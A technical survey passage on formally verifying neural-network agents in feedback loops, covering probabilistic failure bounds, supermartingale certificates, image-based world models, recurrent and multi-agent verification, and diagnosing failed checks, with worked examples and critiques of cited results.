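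Some safe loops have no ReLU certificate. If every safe piecewise-linear loop with a known starting state had one with rational weights, a program could try all such networks in turn while also simulating the loop, and it would eventually find either a certificate or a violation. The program would therefore decide whether any such loop is safe, a problem known to be undecidable.

When the agent is unsafe, the search fails in much the same way. With c = 2.5, runs move away from the centre, so no Lyapunov function exists and the training cycle would produce counterexamples forever. One way to tell the two cases apart is to simulate the loop from the counterexamples. From x = 1, the run leaves the safe range at step 4, so the agent is unsafe. In the delayed example, the run from (0, 1) dies out, which suggests trying a different certificate. Bounded model checking can do the same check for all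 starting states at once, up to a chosen number of steps.

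## Random environments, camera inputs and learned environment models

A transition relation lists what the environment may do without attaching probabilities. This works well when disturbances are small and bounded. When a rare event such as a motor fault can cause a failure, the verifier reports a violation however rare the event is. The more useful question is how probable a violation is within k steps:

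Pr(a run from x reaches a bad state within k steps) ≤ p, for every initial state x.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.001 chance of failing at each step, independently of other steps. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the chance of failure per step would have to be at most about 0.00001.

In a closed loop, failures at different steps are rarely independent, because the state carries the effects of earlier events forward. Take the running example with c = 0.5 and add a wind that blows from one side:

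x′ = x + 0.5·N(x) + d = 0.5·x + d.

At each step, d is 3 (a gust) with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and the gusts are independent. Runs start with the state x between 0 and 2, and x is safe up to 5. A gust takes x past 5 only if x is already above 4, so the risk at the next step is 0.1 in that case and zero otherwise.

To calculate the risk over several steps, we can divide the safe states into three intervals. Without a gust, every state moves to the interval below, or stays in the same interval if it is already in the lowest. With a gust, it moves to the interval above, or fails if it is in the highest. We can therefore compute F_k, the probability of failing within k steps, from the probabilities for k − 1 steps. For the middle interval, for example, F_k is 0.9 times F_{k−1} for the lowest interval plus 0.1 times F_{k−1} for the highest.

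| Steps | From 0 to 2 | Above 2, up to 4 | Above 4, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.665 |

Assuming that steps fail independently can badly underestimate the risk here. A tester who runs many three-step simulations from the lowest interval will see about one failure per 1,000 runs, or 0.00033 per step. Extrapolating this to 1,000 independent steps gives a 28% chance of failure, but the true figure is 62.5%. The estimate is too low because the short tests always restart near the centre, while in a long run a gust often arrives when the state is still displaced by earlier gusts.

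A limit on the risk per step is still useful if it holds in every state and after every history. If the chance of failing at the next step is never above 0.001, the 63% is a valid upper bound even if the steps aren't independent. But in this example the limit would have to be 0.1, which gives a bound of almost 100% for 1,000 steps.

If the agent runs forever, it is certain to fail, because three gusts in a row cause failure from any state and will eventually occur. Probabilistic requirements therefore usually include a time limit or specify that the agent must reach a target before it fails.

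### Reducing the loop to a finite model

The three intervals, together with the failed state, form a finite Markov model. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such models automatically for trained agents. Their tool, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. It starts with boxes that cover the initial states.
2. It splits each box into parts on which the network always picks the same action.
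3. For each part and each random outcome, it computes a box that contains all the possible next states.
4. It repeats this for k steps. A program called PRISM then computes the highest failure probability, assuming that the state is always in the worst part of its box.

The result is an upper bound on the true probability for every state in an initial box. The method needs a known environment model, a finite set of actions, and a finite number of random outcomes with known probabilities. Failures don't have to be independent, because the boxes track the state.

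Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, where a fault executes an action twice with probability 0.2. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. Analysing seven steps took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum model had about 160,000 states. For some starting regions, the tool proved that failure within seven steps was impossible. A step lasts 0.05 seconds in the standard pendulum task and 0.02 seconds in the standard cart task, so seven steps would cover only 0.35 and 0.14 seconds.

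*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the method to agents that choose their actions at random, as the original Pensieve does. Action probabilities differ between states in the same box, so each transition in the finite model has a range of probabilities. The tool splits a box until these ranges are narrow enough, and PRISM uses the worst values within them.

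| Task | Steps | Lowest bound on failure | Highest bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing (larger starting region) | 20 | 0 (33 minutes) | 0.63 (30 minutes) |
| Following a car without hitting it | 7 | 0.031 (152 minutes) | 0.62 (29 minutes) |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 (69 minutes) | 0.057 (71 minutes) |

The bounds in each row differ only because the tool used different settings. For the ball, describing sets with octagons instead of rectangles proved that an agent with a reported bound of 0.63 could not fail within 20 steps. A high bound may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous agent. In the wind example, if we merge the upper two intervals, we have to assume that any gust from the merged interval causes a failure, and the three-step bound rises from 0.001 to 0.028.

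The 2022 paper also contains a formula that would make the bounds invalid if the tool used it as printed. An action's highest probability comes from combining the highest score for that action with the lowest scores for the others, but the printed formula replaces each of those lowest scores with 1 minus its value. For two actions that both have a score of exactly 0, the true probability is 0.5, but the formula gives an upper bound of 0.27. This is probably a misprint, but the code is worth checking before reusing the method.

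### Certificates that hold on average

Errors in a finite model build up with each step, so longer runs need a model with more states. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) avoids a fixed time limit by extending certificates to random environments. A deterministic certificate V has to fall at every step, which a random disturbance can make impossible, so the paper requires V to fall only on average.

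Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, proves that a run reaches a target with probability at least p without entering an unsafe state first. V must be continuous and satisfy four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
- E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), where ε is a fixed positive number and E is the average over the random disturbance.

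A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. If it is never negative and starts at 1 or less, its probability of ever reaching a level L is at most 1/L. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 coin, never goes into debt and plays only games that are fair or unfavorable has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding 10 coins. With L = 1/(1 − p), the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 − p. Because V falls by at least ε on average, a run can't continue forever without reaching either the target or the level L.

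For the wind example, let the target be x ≤ 1 and try V(x) = x/2. The initial states have V ≤ 1 and the unsafe states have V > 2.5, so p = 0.6. The average gust is 0.3, which gives

E[V(x′)] = (0.5·x + 0.3)/2 = V(x) − (0.25·x − 0.15).

Outside the target, x is above 1 and V falls by at least 0.1 on average, although a gust can raise it from 1 to 2 in one step. V therefore proves that a run has at least a 60% probability of reaching the target safely.

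The true probability is above 99.8%, so this certificate is valid but weak. A stronger certificate would follow the true risk, which stays very low up to 4 and then rises steeply. Žikelić and colleagues use a neural network for V because it can learn such shapes.

The guarantee has no time limit, but it requires the probability distribution of the disturbance to be known exactly and the system to stay within a closed and bounded set of states. The dynamics and the agent must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a constant multiple of any change in their inputs. This lets a verifier check a grid of states and bound what happens between them. The method cannot prove p = 1 when there are unsafe states, because 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

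Žikelić and colleagues applied the method to three nonlinear reinforcement learning tasks with random disturbances. It can train an agent from scratch, verify an existing one, or adjust one that fails the check. The certificate doesn't cover what happens after a run reaches the target. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) presents continuous-time certificates for reaching a target and staying there. It applies them to a pendulum with a neural controller and random disturbances.

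### Sampling whole runs

The simplest method is to simulate many runs and count the failures. The steps within a run depend on each other, but separate runs are independent if each has its own random start and disturbances. If none of n runs fails, the failure probability per run is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.001 takes 2,995 runs without a failure. If some runs fail, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the probability to within one percentage point at the same confidence.

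The size of the network affects only how long each run takes, and the method needs no equations for the environment. However, the result holds only for the run length and the distribution of starting states used in the test, while the finite model and the certificate both cover every initial state. An agent that always fails from one start in 10,000 would pass most tests of 3,000 runs. Showing that a failure is rarer than one in a million takes about three million runs. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long runs among the open problems.

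Their survey describes sampling trajectories as a way to verify larger systems, but gives figures only for single invocations. On the aircraft collision-avoidance network mentioned earlier, the sampling method RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the failing inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. PREMAP was slower but had no such error.

Statistical guarantees for single decisions are much weaker than guarantees for whole runs. Some methods override an agent's action whenever they estimate it is unsafe, and each estimate has a small chance of being wrong. Žikelić and colleagues point out that these errors accumulate from state to state, so the methods are unsuitable for long runs.

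### Putting a camera in the loop

All these methods require a model of what the agent observes in each state. The Turtlebot's laser readings follow from simple geometry, but an agent with a camera receives an image. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, and no formula gives their values for a real scene. If the verifier lets every pixel take any value, it has to include images of every possible scene in every state, and it can then rule out almost none of the agent's actions.

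The usual solution is to train a second neural network, g, to generate the image for a given state x. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of the loop as

x′ = x + δ·(F(x) + B·N(g(x, z)) + ε).

This is CLIPPER's formula, except that the agent receives the image g(x, z) instead of the state. The input z, called a latent, accounts for differences between images taken in the same state, such as lighting. The verifier considers every z in a given range. The loop is then an ordinary closed loop with a larger network, so reachability tools can handle it in principle.

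Sydney Katz and colleagues used this approach in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022) to check that an aircraft stays on the runway while taxiing. A camera on the wing produces images of 8 by 16 pixels. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from each image, and a fixed rule sets the steering. Katz and colleagues trained the image model as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from the training images.

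Their GAN had 2.76 million parameters, too many to verify easily, so they trained a smaller network of 232,000 parameters to imitate it. They then divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells and analysed the loop with standard verifiers. The training images came from a flight simulator, so three layers of approximation separate the verified model from a real camera: the smaller network, the GAN and the simulator.

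Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak later introduced a harder test, in which a car must stop before hitting an obstacle. Its braking controller, trained by deep reinforcement learning, receives the car's speed and a distance that another network estimates from the image. Their 2025 method left 38% of the starting states undecided for grey images and gave no result for colour images at the full rate of 20 decisions per second.

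### One image per state

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this difficulty to the GAN's latents. The latents have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values correspond to realistic conditions, and wide ranges of values produce many images the camera would never take. The paper's image model has no latents and generates exactly one 96-by-96-pixel image for each state.

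They trained the model to reproduce the parts of the image that affect the agent's action. To find these parts, they covered one patch of an image at a time and measured how much the action changed. They also penalised any difference between the agent's action on the generated image and its action on the real one.

They tested the model on four tasks with agents trained by reinforcement learning, each over 20 steps. Its average action error was 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than a GAN's, and the computed bounds on how well each run meets the requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

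To find the source of the remaining looseness, Geng and colleagues replaced the bounds on the image model and the agent with ranges found by dense sampling, and compared the results. On average, the images and the agent's response to them still caused 67% to 78% of the excess width, depending on the task, and the environment's dynamics caused the rest.

This affects where a tool should split the set of starting states. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe starts, the tool has to split it along the boundary between them. If the bounds are just too loose, the best split is the one that most reduces the range of images the agent will receive. To find it, the tool tries halving the cell along each variable, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the agent's actions in the two runs. It then splits the cell along the variable with the largest total.

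On the cart and pole task, the requirement limits the pole's angle, which hardly depends on the cart's speed. But the speed determines where the cart will be in later images. The action-guided rule made 34% of its cuts along the speed dimension, while a rule based on the requirement alone made 6%. After 800 seconds, the action-guided rule had left 8.2% of the starting states undecided, compared with 63.4% for the other rule. On the braking task, even the action-guided rule left 55.6% undecided.

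The narrower bounds come partly from leaving out real variation. A model with one image per state cannot represent a change in the weather, so a proof based on it doesn't cover one.

### Images for a range of conditions

Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents but gave them a physical meaning. They generated simulated camera images under known conditions, such as different lighting, and used those conditions as z, so a range for z corresponds to a range of actual conditions. The state determines the geometry of the scene, and z adjusts its appearance by rescaling and shifting values inside the network.

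Their models have 29,000 to 231,000 parameters and reproduce unseen frames better than the GANs. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the colour model for the braking task scores 0.823 and the GAN 0.489. For taxiing, the best model scores 0.904 and the small network from 2022 scores 0.849.

The verification procedure for the braking task divides the starting states into 10,000 cells. It first simulates many runs from each cell to look for a collision. It then applies forward reachability analysis with increasingly fine splitting, and finally analyzes backward from the collision states.

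| Image model | Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a violation | Undecided | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows use the same GAN, so verification is possible despite its latents, given enough computing time. Backward analysis settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. In the last row, the procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of the undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that a complete analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

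An agent can be unsafe even when the verifier decides every cell. In the grey version, more than a third of the cells contain a starting state from which the car hits the obstacle, at least in the model.

The colour result also applies to a modified agent. The original estimates distance with an attention network, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with a smaller convolutional network because verifiers handle attention networks poorly. In ten GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with the replacement, but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The replacement was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 metres for the attention network.

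The proofs let z change freely at every step, although the weather usually changes little during one braking manoeuvre. They remain valid, but a violation that requires the light to flicker 20 times per second may be spurious.

### From the image model to the real camera

Both groups acknowledge that their proofs hold only for the loop with the image model in it. A proof carries over to the real loop if the model can generate every image the real camera could take. Matching every pixel is unrealistic, but in every state the agent's action on the real image need only be within η of its action on some image that the model can generate. If the verifier allows for errors of up to η in every action, a proof of safety would then hold for the real loop.

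As with sensor errors, the size of action error that is harmless depends on the loop. In the running example without wind, an action error of up to η can push the state at most η from the centre if c = 0.5, but up to 19·η if c = 1.9. With η = 0.3, the loop with c = 0.5 stays within 0.3 of the centre, while the loop with c = 1.9 can reach 5.7 and leave the safe range.

Neither group establishes such an η. Akinwande and colleagues measure how closely the generated images match unseen simulated frames. Geng and colleagues also compare actions and whole runs, which is more informative. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, removing the latents cut the average image error about 21-fold. But runs with the generated images still differed from runs with the original images by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 3.52% for the GAN. Penalising differences in the agent's actions reduced the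 difference between runs to 0.07%. However, the penalty ties the image model to one agent, so engineers who retrain the agent have to check the model again.

These measurements are averages, but a safety proof needs a limit that holds in every state the loop can reach. One alternative is to allow a wide set of responses, as the transition relation for Aurora does, and accept more false alarms. But a wide set can still leave out real behaviour. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, the GAN produced much wider bounds than the model without latents, yet its images were further from the camera's on average.

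Sampling could provide a statistical limit on the action error. If 3,000 randomly chosen images all give an error below η, then with 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of images chosen in the same way give an error above η. But an agent that makes 20 decisions per second sees 1,000 images in 50 seconds. If 0.1% of images exceeded the limit and the errors were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one such image in that time. The agent's actions also determine which images it sees, so it may see badly modelled ones far more often than a random sample suggests.

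Geng and colleagues suggest, as future work, a statistical bound on how far a whole run of the real system departs from the corresponding run of the model. Each run would count as one sample, so dependence between its steps would not matter. This would require many runs of the real system, but the same runs could be reused for every requirement that the model meets with enough margin. The combined guarantee would be probabilistic, even if the proof about the model covered every case.

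## Agents that carry memory and agents that act together

The agents described so far choose each action from their current input alone. When such an agent needs the past, as Aurora does, its designers put a fixed number of old readings into the input. A recurrent agent instead keeps a memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state, and updates it at every step:

(a_t, h_{t+1}) = r(o_t, h_t).

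Here o_t is the observation, h_t the hidden state and a_t the action. The hidden state lets the agent act on things its sensors no longer detect, such as an obstacle it has just passed. But it also adds a second feedback path to the loop, alongside the one through the environment, so each state of the transition system has to include both the environment's state and the agent's hidden state.

### Memory values that no history can produce

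Take an agent with a single memory unit,

h′ = ReLU(h + o − 1),

where h starts at 0 and every observation o lies between 0 and 1. At the first step h + o − 1 is at most 0, so h stays at 0, and the same happens at every later step. Suppose the agent drives into an obstacle only when h is above 0.5. No run ever triggers this.

A query that allows any h between 0 and 1 still returns SAT, for example with h = 0.6. Running the network on that input reproduces the violation, but no sequence of observations leads to h = 0.6. A hidden state is feasible if some history of the agent's interactions produces it, and here only h = 0 is feasible.

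Choosing a precondition for ordinary inputs poses the same difficulty, but it is worse for memory. An engineer can often say which sensor readings are realistic, but the numbers in a hidden state get their meaning from training, and nobody knows in advance which combinations can occur.

Starting from the true initial memory solves this example, because h = 0 is an inductive invariant and one query proves it. Other cases need more precision. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a network whose memory z follows

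z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z), with y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

for inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. Interval bounds place y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. If we treat the two as independent, y₁ − y₂ can be 1, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. In fact y₁ never exceeds y₂, and z stays at 0 forever. An exact encoding proves this but takes longer to solve.

### Proofs about recurrent agents

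*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) extended unrolling to recurrent agents. The agent had 16 recurrent ReLU units and balanced a pendulum by pushing it one way or the other with a fixed force. A second ReLU network approximated the pendulum's motion, so the results hold for that approximation. In one counterexample, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the agent pushes the same way three times, and the pendulum tips past the limit.

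Their tool checked up to eight steps. At each step it rebuilds the memory from the first observation, so eight steps need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer. Passing each observation unchanged to the copy that needs it, instead of multiplying all the observations by their weights in the first layer, cut the eight-step problem from 11,130 variables to 4,970. The solving time fell from between 4 and 12 minutes to under a second.

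*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) defines each hidden state from the previous one, so eight steps need only eight copies. The 2025 method also computes bounds that fix the status of many neurons before the exact solver starts. Hosseini and colleagues compared all three methods on a simulated lunar lander in wind, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement limits the lander's tilt after a given number of steps. The table gives the range of times for three limits.

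| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 8 | No answer in 10,000 s | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | No answer in 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The paper reports a roughly tenfold gain over the 2023 method at longer horizons, but its figures for ten steps show a gain of about fourfold. As printed, the bound-based check tests a linear requirement only at the two corners of the box where all variables are at their lowest or all at their highest. For x and y between 0 and 1, both corners satisfy x − y ≤ 0.5, but x = 1, y = 0 does not, so the check would miss this violation. Testing every corner, or just the worst one, would catch it.

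In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio described a sound method for verifying runs of unlimited length but reported no experiments. The method computes every action the agent could take while the state stays in a safe set C, then checks that each of these actions leads from any state in C back into C. The check ignores which actions go with which states, as reachability analysis does when it uses independent intervals, so it fails on the running example with c = 0.5 even though that loop is safe.

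The 2025 method instead computes the reachable states and memories together and stops when a new set adds nothing to the earlier ones. Hosseini and colleagues report using it to verify that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever, in a piecewise-linear approximation of the real dynamics. Each query took under 12 seconds. The printed requirement limits the pole's angle on one side only, which is probably a misprint. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the paper lists a proof for the tightest limit but timeouts for two looser ones. A proof for the tightest limit would also cover the looser ones, so the listed proof may be an error.

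Fixing the number of steps makes these problems decidable, though not easy. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) studied a logic that can express what must happen and what may happen within a fixed number of steps. They proved that verifying properties in this logic is PSPACE-hard even for agents without memory, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with storage that grows polynomially with the problem's size.

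In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) turn the memory into an ordinary input m, add an input t for the time step, and limit m with an invariant, so they never have to copy the network. In their example, the network computes ReLU(m + x), where m is the previous result and x lies between −3 and 3. Each step adds at most 3, so m ≤ 3·(t − 1) always holds, and the output at step 5 is at most 15. One query checks that the bound is an invariant and another checks that it implies the requirement, both on a network of almost the original size. The tool generates candidate bounds from templates and adjusts them when a query fails.

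Their benchmarks come from speaker recognition, where outputs do not affect later inputs. For an agent, this kind of proof would leave out the environment model, so it would not suit requirements such as reaching a target.

Steven Carr, Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu (2021) instead extracted a controller with finitely many memory values from the network. As with an extracted decision tree, a proof about the controller does not automatically apply to the network. The number of memory values can also grow exponentially with the number of units. With ten levels per unit, 4 units have 10,000 combinations and 16 units have 10¹⁶.

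### Estimating violations over feasible memories

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how many feasible hidden states lead to a violation. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, works in three stages:

1. It records which hidden states occur in which environment states during training.
2. It trains a classifier to recognise feasible combinations.
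3. It samples hidden states at random, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how many make the agent choose a forbidden action.

RNN-ProVe was tested on agents that move through a grid with obstacles. For a 4 × 4 grid and four memory units, 23.87% of the sampled hidden states led to a violation, but only 1.42% of the accepted ones did. This grid is small enough to determine the feasible states exactly, and 1.44% of them led to a violation. On a 16 × 16 grid with 12 memory units, the exact method ran out of time after 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe took a fraction of a second once it had its classifier.

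These results are estimates, and some have wide margins of error. RNN-ProVe's estimate for the 16 × 16 grid is 0.79%, with an error of up to 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 3.4%.

The stated error may also be too small. It includes the classifier's error rate over all samples, but the estimate is a share of only the accepted states. In the 4 × 4 grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of the samples, so mistakes on 1% of all samples could affect about 8% of the accepted ones. The one-unit agent is an extreme case because its only feasible value is h = 0, which random sampling from 0 to 1 practically never hits. A classifier that accepts everything below 0.01 would classify about 99% of the samples correctly, but every sample it accepted would be infeasible.

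Nor is the percentage the chance that a deployed agent fails, because uniform sampling ignores how often each hidden state occurs.

### Agents as part of one another's environment

When several agents act together, each is part of the others' environment, so a transition relation for one robot must describe what the other robots do. If it allows them any action, a proof holds whatever they do, but the verifier will report collisions in which another robot drives into a stationary one. If it includes their networks, the state must contain every agent's memory, and n agents over k steps need n·k network copies. Retraining any agent then invalidates the proof.

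Hosseini and colleagues took the second approach with groups of two and four agents that have to spread out over the same number of landmarks. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units. The checks covered up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

Both requirements concern only the first agent. The first is that it reaches a landmark and stays there, and the second is that it keeps returning to one, so neither rules out collisions. The paper reports that only one requirement holds, which according to the printed formulas is the requirement to stay. That is impossible, because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the other formula. The two formulas were probably swapped.

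### When checking agents one by one is enough

Marzari and colleagues state in their survey that decentralised agents, which act only on their own observations and memories, can be checked independently. The least safe agent then determines the safety of the whole system. This follows from their definition, in which a team violates its requirement exactly when at least one agent violates its own. Many team requirements do not have this form.

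Suppose two robots stand in cells 1 and 3 of a corridor, with cell 2 empty between them. Each robot must never enter an occupied cell, and a verifier may prove that each network obeys this rule for all observations and all feasible memories. If both robots enter cell 2 at the same step, they still collide without breaking the rule. A query about one network cannot express this violation because it depends on both robots' actions.

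Checking each robot separately is enough if their rules together prevent the collision. For example, if robot 2 must wait whenever robot 1 is two cells away, proving that robot 2 obeys this rule is enough to rule out the collision. But if both robots must wait, they can stand facing each other forever, which is safe but gets nothing done.

The alternative is a single query that contains both networks and requires their observations to come from the same arrangement of robots and their memories to be ones that can occur together. For example, two robots might both see a signal at the start, with robot 1 going first if it was red and robot 2 going first if it was green. Either robot can remember either color, but they never remember different ones. A query that lets their memories vary separately would allow both robots to go first and report a collision that cannot happen. Marzari and colleagues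 list two related open questions: when separate checks guarantee the safety of a team, and how to account for coordination stored in hidden states.

The failure rates of individual agents do not combine simply into a rate for the team either. Marzari and Marchesini also tested pairs of agents that must both push when they stand in front of a box. They define the team's failure rate as that of its worst agent, and report an average of 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid. If both agents failed at that rate but never at the same time, the team would fail in 3.46% of cases.

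### Transformers and language-model agents

A transformer policy can take the history itself as input instead of summarising it in a hidden state. Language-model agents also work this way. They read text and write text, including commands to other programs, and the output of those programs is added to the text they read next.

If the history only grows, no state ever repeats, so a search for repeating states cannot find an endless failure. An inductive invariant would have to cover histories of every length. In practice, a model has a maximum input length. If the oldest entries drop out once the history reaches that length, the history becomes a sliding window like Aurora's, but usually much larger.

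The network is also harder to encode. A transformer computes a score sᵢ for each item in the history and gives that item the weight

e^{sᵢ} / (e^{s₁} + e^{s₂} + … + e^{sₙ}).

Each score is a product of quantities that both depend on the input, so neither the scores nor the weights are piecewise linear, and bounds on them can quickly become loose. For example, if the scores of two items can each range from −1 to 1, the first item's weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88.

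The number of possible inputs also makes language models hard to verify. They read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens. If the agent reads web pages or messages from people, the transition relation has to allow almost any of these sequences.

Marzari and colleagues still describe transformer policies as an open direction in 2026. Their comparison of methods has only one transformer entry, which covers single invocations and which they mark as not ready for reinforcement learning. It has no closed-loop proof for a transformer policy and no entry for language-model agents. Hosseini and colleagues say their framework could accommodate other networks with memory, including state-space models such as Mamba, but their experiments with memory used only recurrent networks.

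Testing a language-model agent on randomly chosen tasks, like sampling whole runs, gives only a statistical limit on its failure rate for tasks chosen the same way. That limit does not apply to a web page written to mislead the agent, because the page's author does not choose the text at random.

A verifier can prove some properties of an agent without analysing its network if other software limits what the agent can do. Suppose a program carries out the agent's commands and rejects every command that would delete a file. To prove that the agent cannot delete files through this program, a verifier can assume that the agent might output any text, and check only the program. The proof then holds for any network, but it covers only what the program controls.

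## Diagnosing and repairing an agent that fails the check

Suppose a tool reports that the running example, started within 1 of the centre, may leave the safe range at step 4. If c really is 2.5, the report is correct and the agent needs to change. The report is a false alarm if the transition relation T allows c = 2.5 but the real c never exceeds 1.5, or if c is 0.5 and the tool treats x and N(x) as independent.

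### Finding the cause

It makes sense to look for a real violation first, because simulation and gradient attacks take little compute and replaying a failing run correctly confirms that the violation is real. If they find nothing, the next step is to tighten the analysis, which requires no new knowledge of the environment.

| Cause | Evidence | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent violates the requirement | A counterexample replays on the deployed network and in the real environment | The agent |
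| The environment model is too wide | The run is possible in the model but needs a transition that the real environment cannot make | The transition relation T |
| The analysis is too loose | Simulated runs of the model stay safe, and the overlap with the unsafe set shrinks or vanishes as the tool splits more finely | The bounds, the splitting or the merging of sets |
| The query is too hard | The verifier reaches its time limit | The number of steps, the size of the starting set or the number of network copies |

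Kresse and colleagues automate part of this diagnosis. Their reachability tool merges boxes to save time, which can add states that no run reaches. When a merged box fails the check, the tool goes back one step and recomputes it from the original, unmerged boxes. If the failure disappears, merging caused it, and the tool stops merging at that place and time step. The tool also divides the time between two decisions into 10 segments, and into 100 if it finds a violation. A failure that remains after both refinements can still be a false alarm, because each box is an over-approximation.

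Sometimes the cause of a failed check stays unclear. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around two obstacles. It had no collisions in 1,000 random runs, but the analysis found a possible violation at the third step. The runs show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so the violation may be a rare failure or a false alarm.

If verification times out, the property may or may not hold. Splitting the starting set and verifying each part separately helps locate the difficulty, and the result for any part that finishes is final. Replacing one long unrolled query with several short ones can also help, as the work on explanations below shows.

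Before changing the agent, one should also check that some agent could meet the requirement. In a cruise-control benchmark, a car must not hit the car ahead, and it can brake at up to 100 m/s² (about ten times what an ordinary car can manage). At a closing speed of 50 m/s, it needs 50²/(2·100) = 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. If the starting set includes a gap of 10 metres at that speed, no controller can pass the check. States from which no sequence of actions avoids a violation form the losing set. One can remove them from the starting set, but must then make sure by other means that the system never starts there.

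### Explaining a run of several steps

A real counterexample shows what the agent did, but not which of its many inputs mattered. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation of a k-step run as a set of inputs at each step. If those inputs keep their values from the run, the network must choose the same k actions, whatever values the other inputs take within the limits set by T. A verifier can check a proposed explanation by fixing those inputs and searching for a run with a different action. If the result is UNSAT, the explanation is valid.

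Explanations can be much shorter when they use the links between steps instead of treating each step separately. A turn shifts the Turtlebot's distance readings by one place, so fixing a reading at the first step usually fixes its copy at the second, and the explanation doesn't need to list both.

Checking an explanation directly takes k copies of the network. Bassan and colleagues propose two ways to use smaller queries:

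- **The incremental method** starts with every input fixed. It frees the inputs of the first step one at a time, keeping fixed any whose release could change the first action, and then moves to the second step. By then the first action is guaranteed, so the query can treat it as a constant and needs only one copy of the network.
- **The reverse method** looks for small sets of inputs that could change an action if they varied. It finds them for single steps and then checks backwards whether the earlier steps allow the change. If they don't, it discards the set as spurious. Every explanation must contain at least one input from each remaining set, so the smallest selection that does this is the smallest explanation.

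The experiments tested the methods on the Turtlebot and on GridWorld, where an agent with eight inputs moves around a 10 × 10 grid. The table shows the results of searching for the smallest explanation on 931 GridWorld runs and 647 Turtlebot runs. Sizes and times are averages over the runs that each method solved.

| Method | GridWorld: inputs, time, solved | Turtlebot: inputs, time, solved |
|---|---|---|
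| Each step separately | 35, 4 s, 98.3% | 17, 77 s, 100% |
| One unrolled query for all steps | 14, 405 s, 29.8% | 6, 2,228 s, 27.1% |
| Incremental | 7, 1,396 s, 17.9% | 6, 637 s, 28.8% |
| Reverse | 7, 39 s, 99.7% | 5, 267 s, 96.8% |

The incremental method does better at an easier task, finding an explanation from which no input can be dropped, even if a smaller explanation exists. It took about 1 second on GridWorld, compared with 304 seconds for unrolling. On the Turtlebot the gain was much smaller (764 seconds compared with 1,084).

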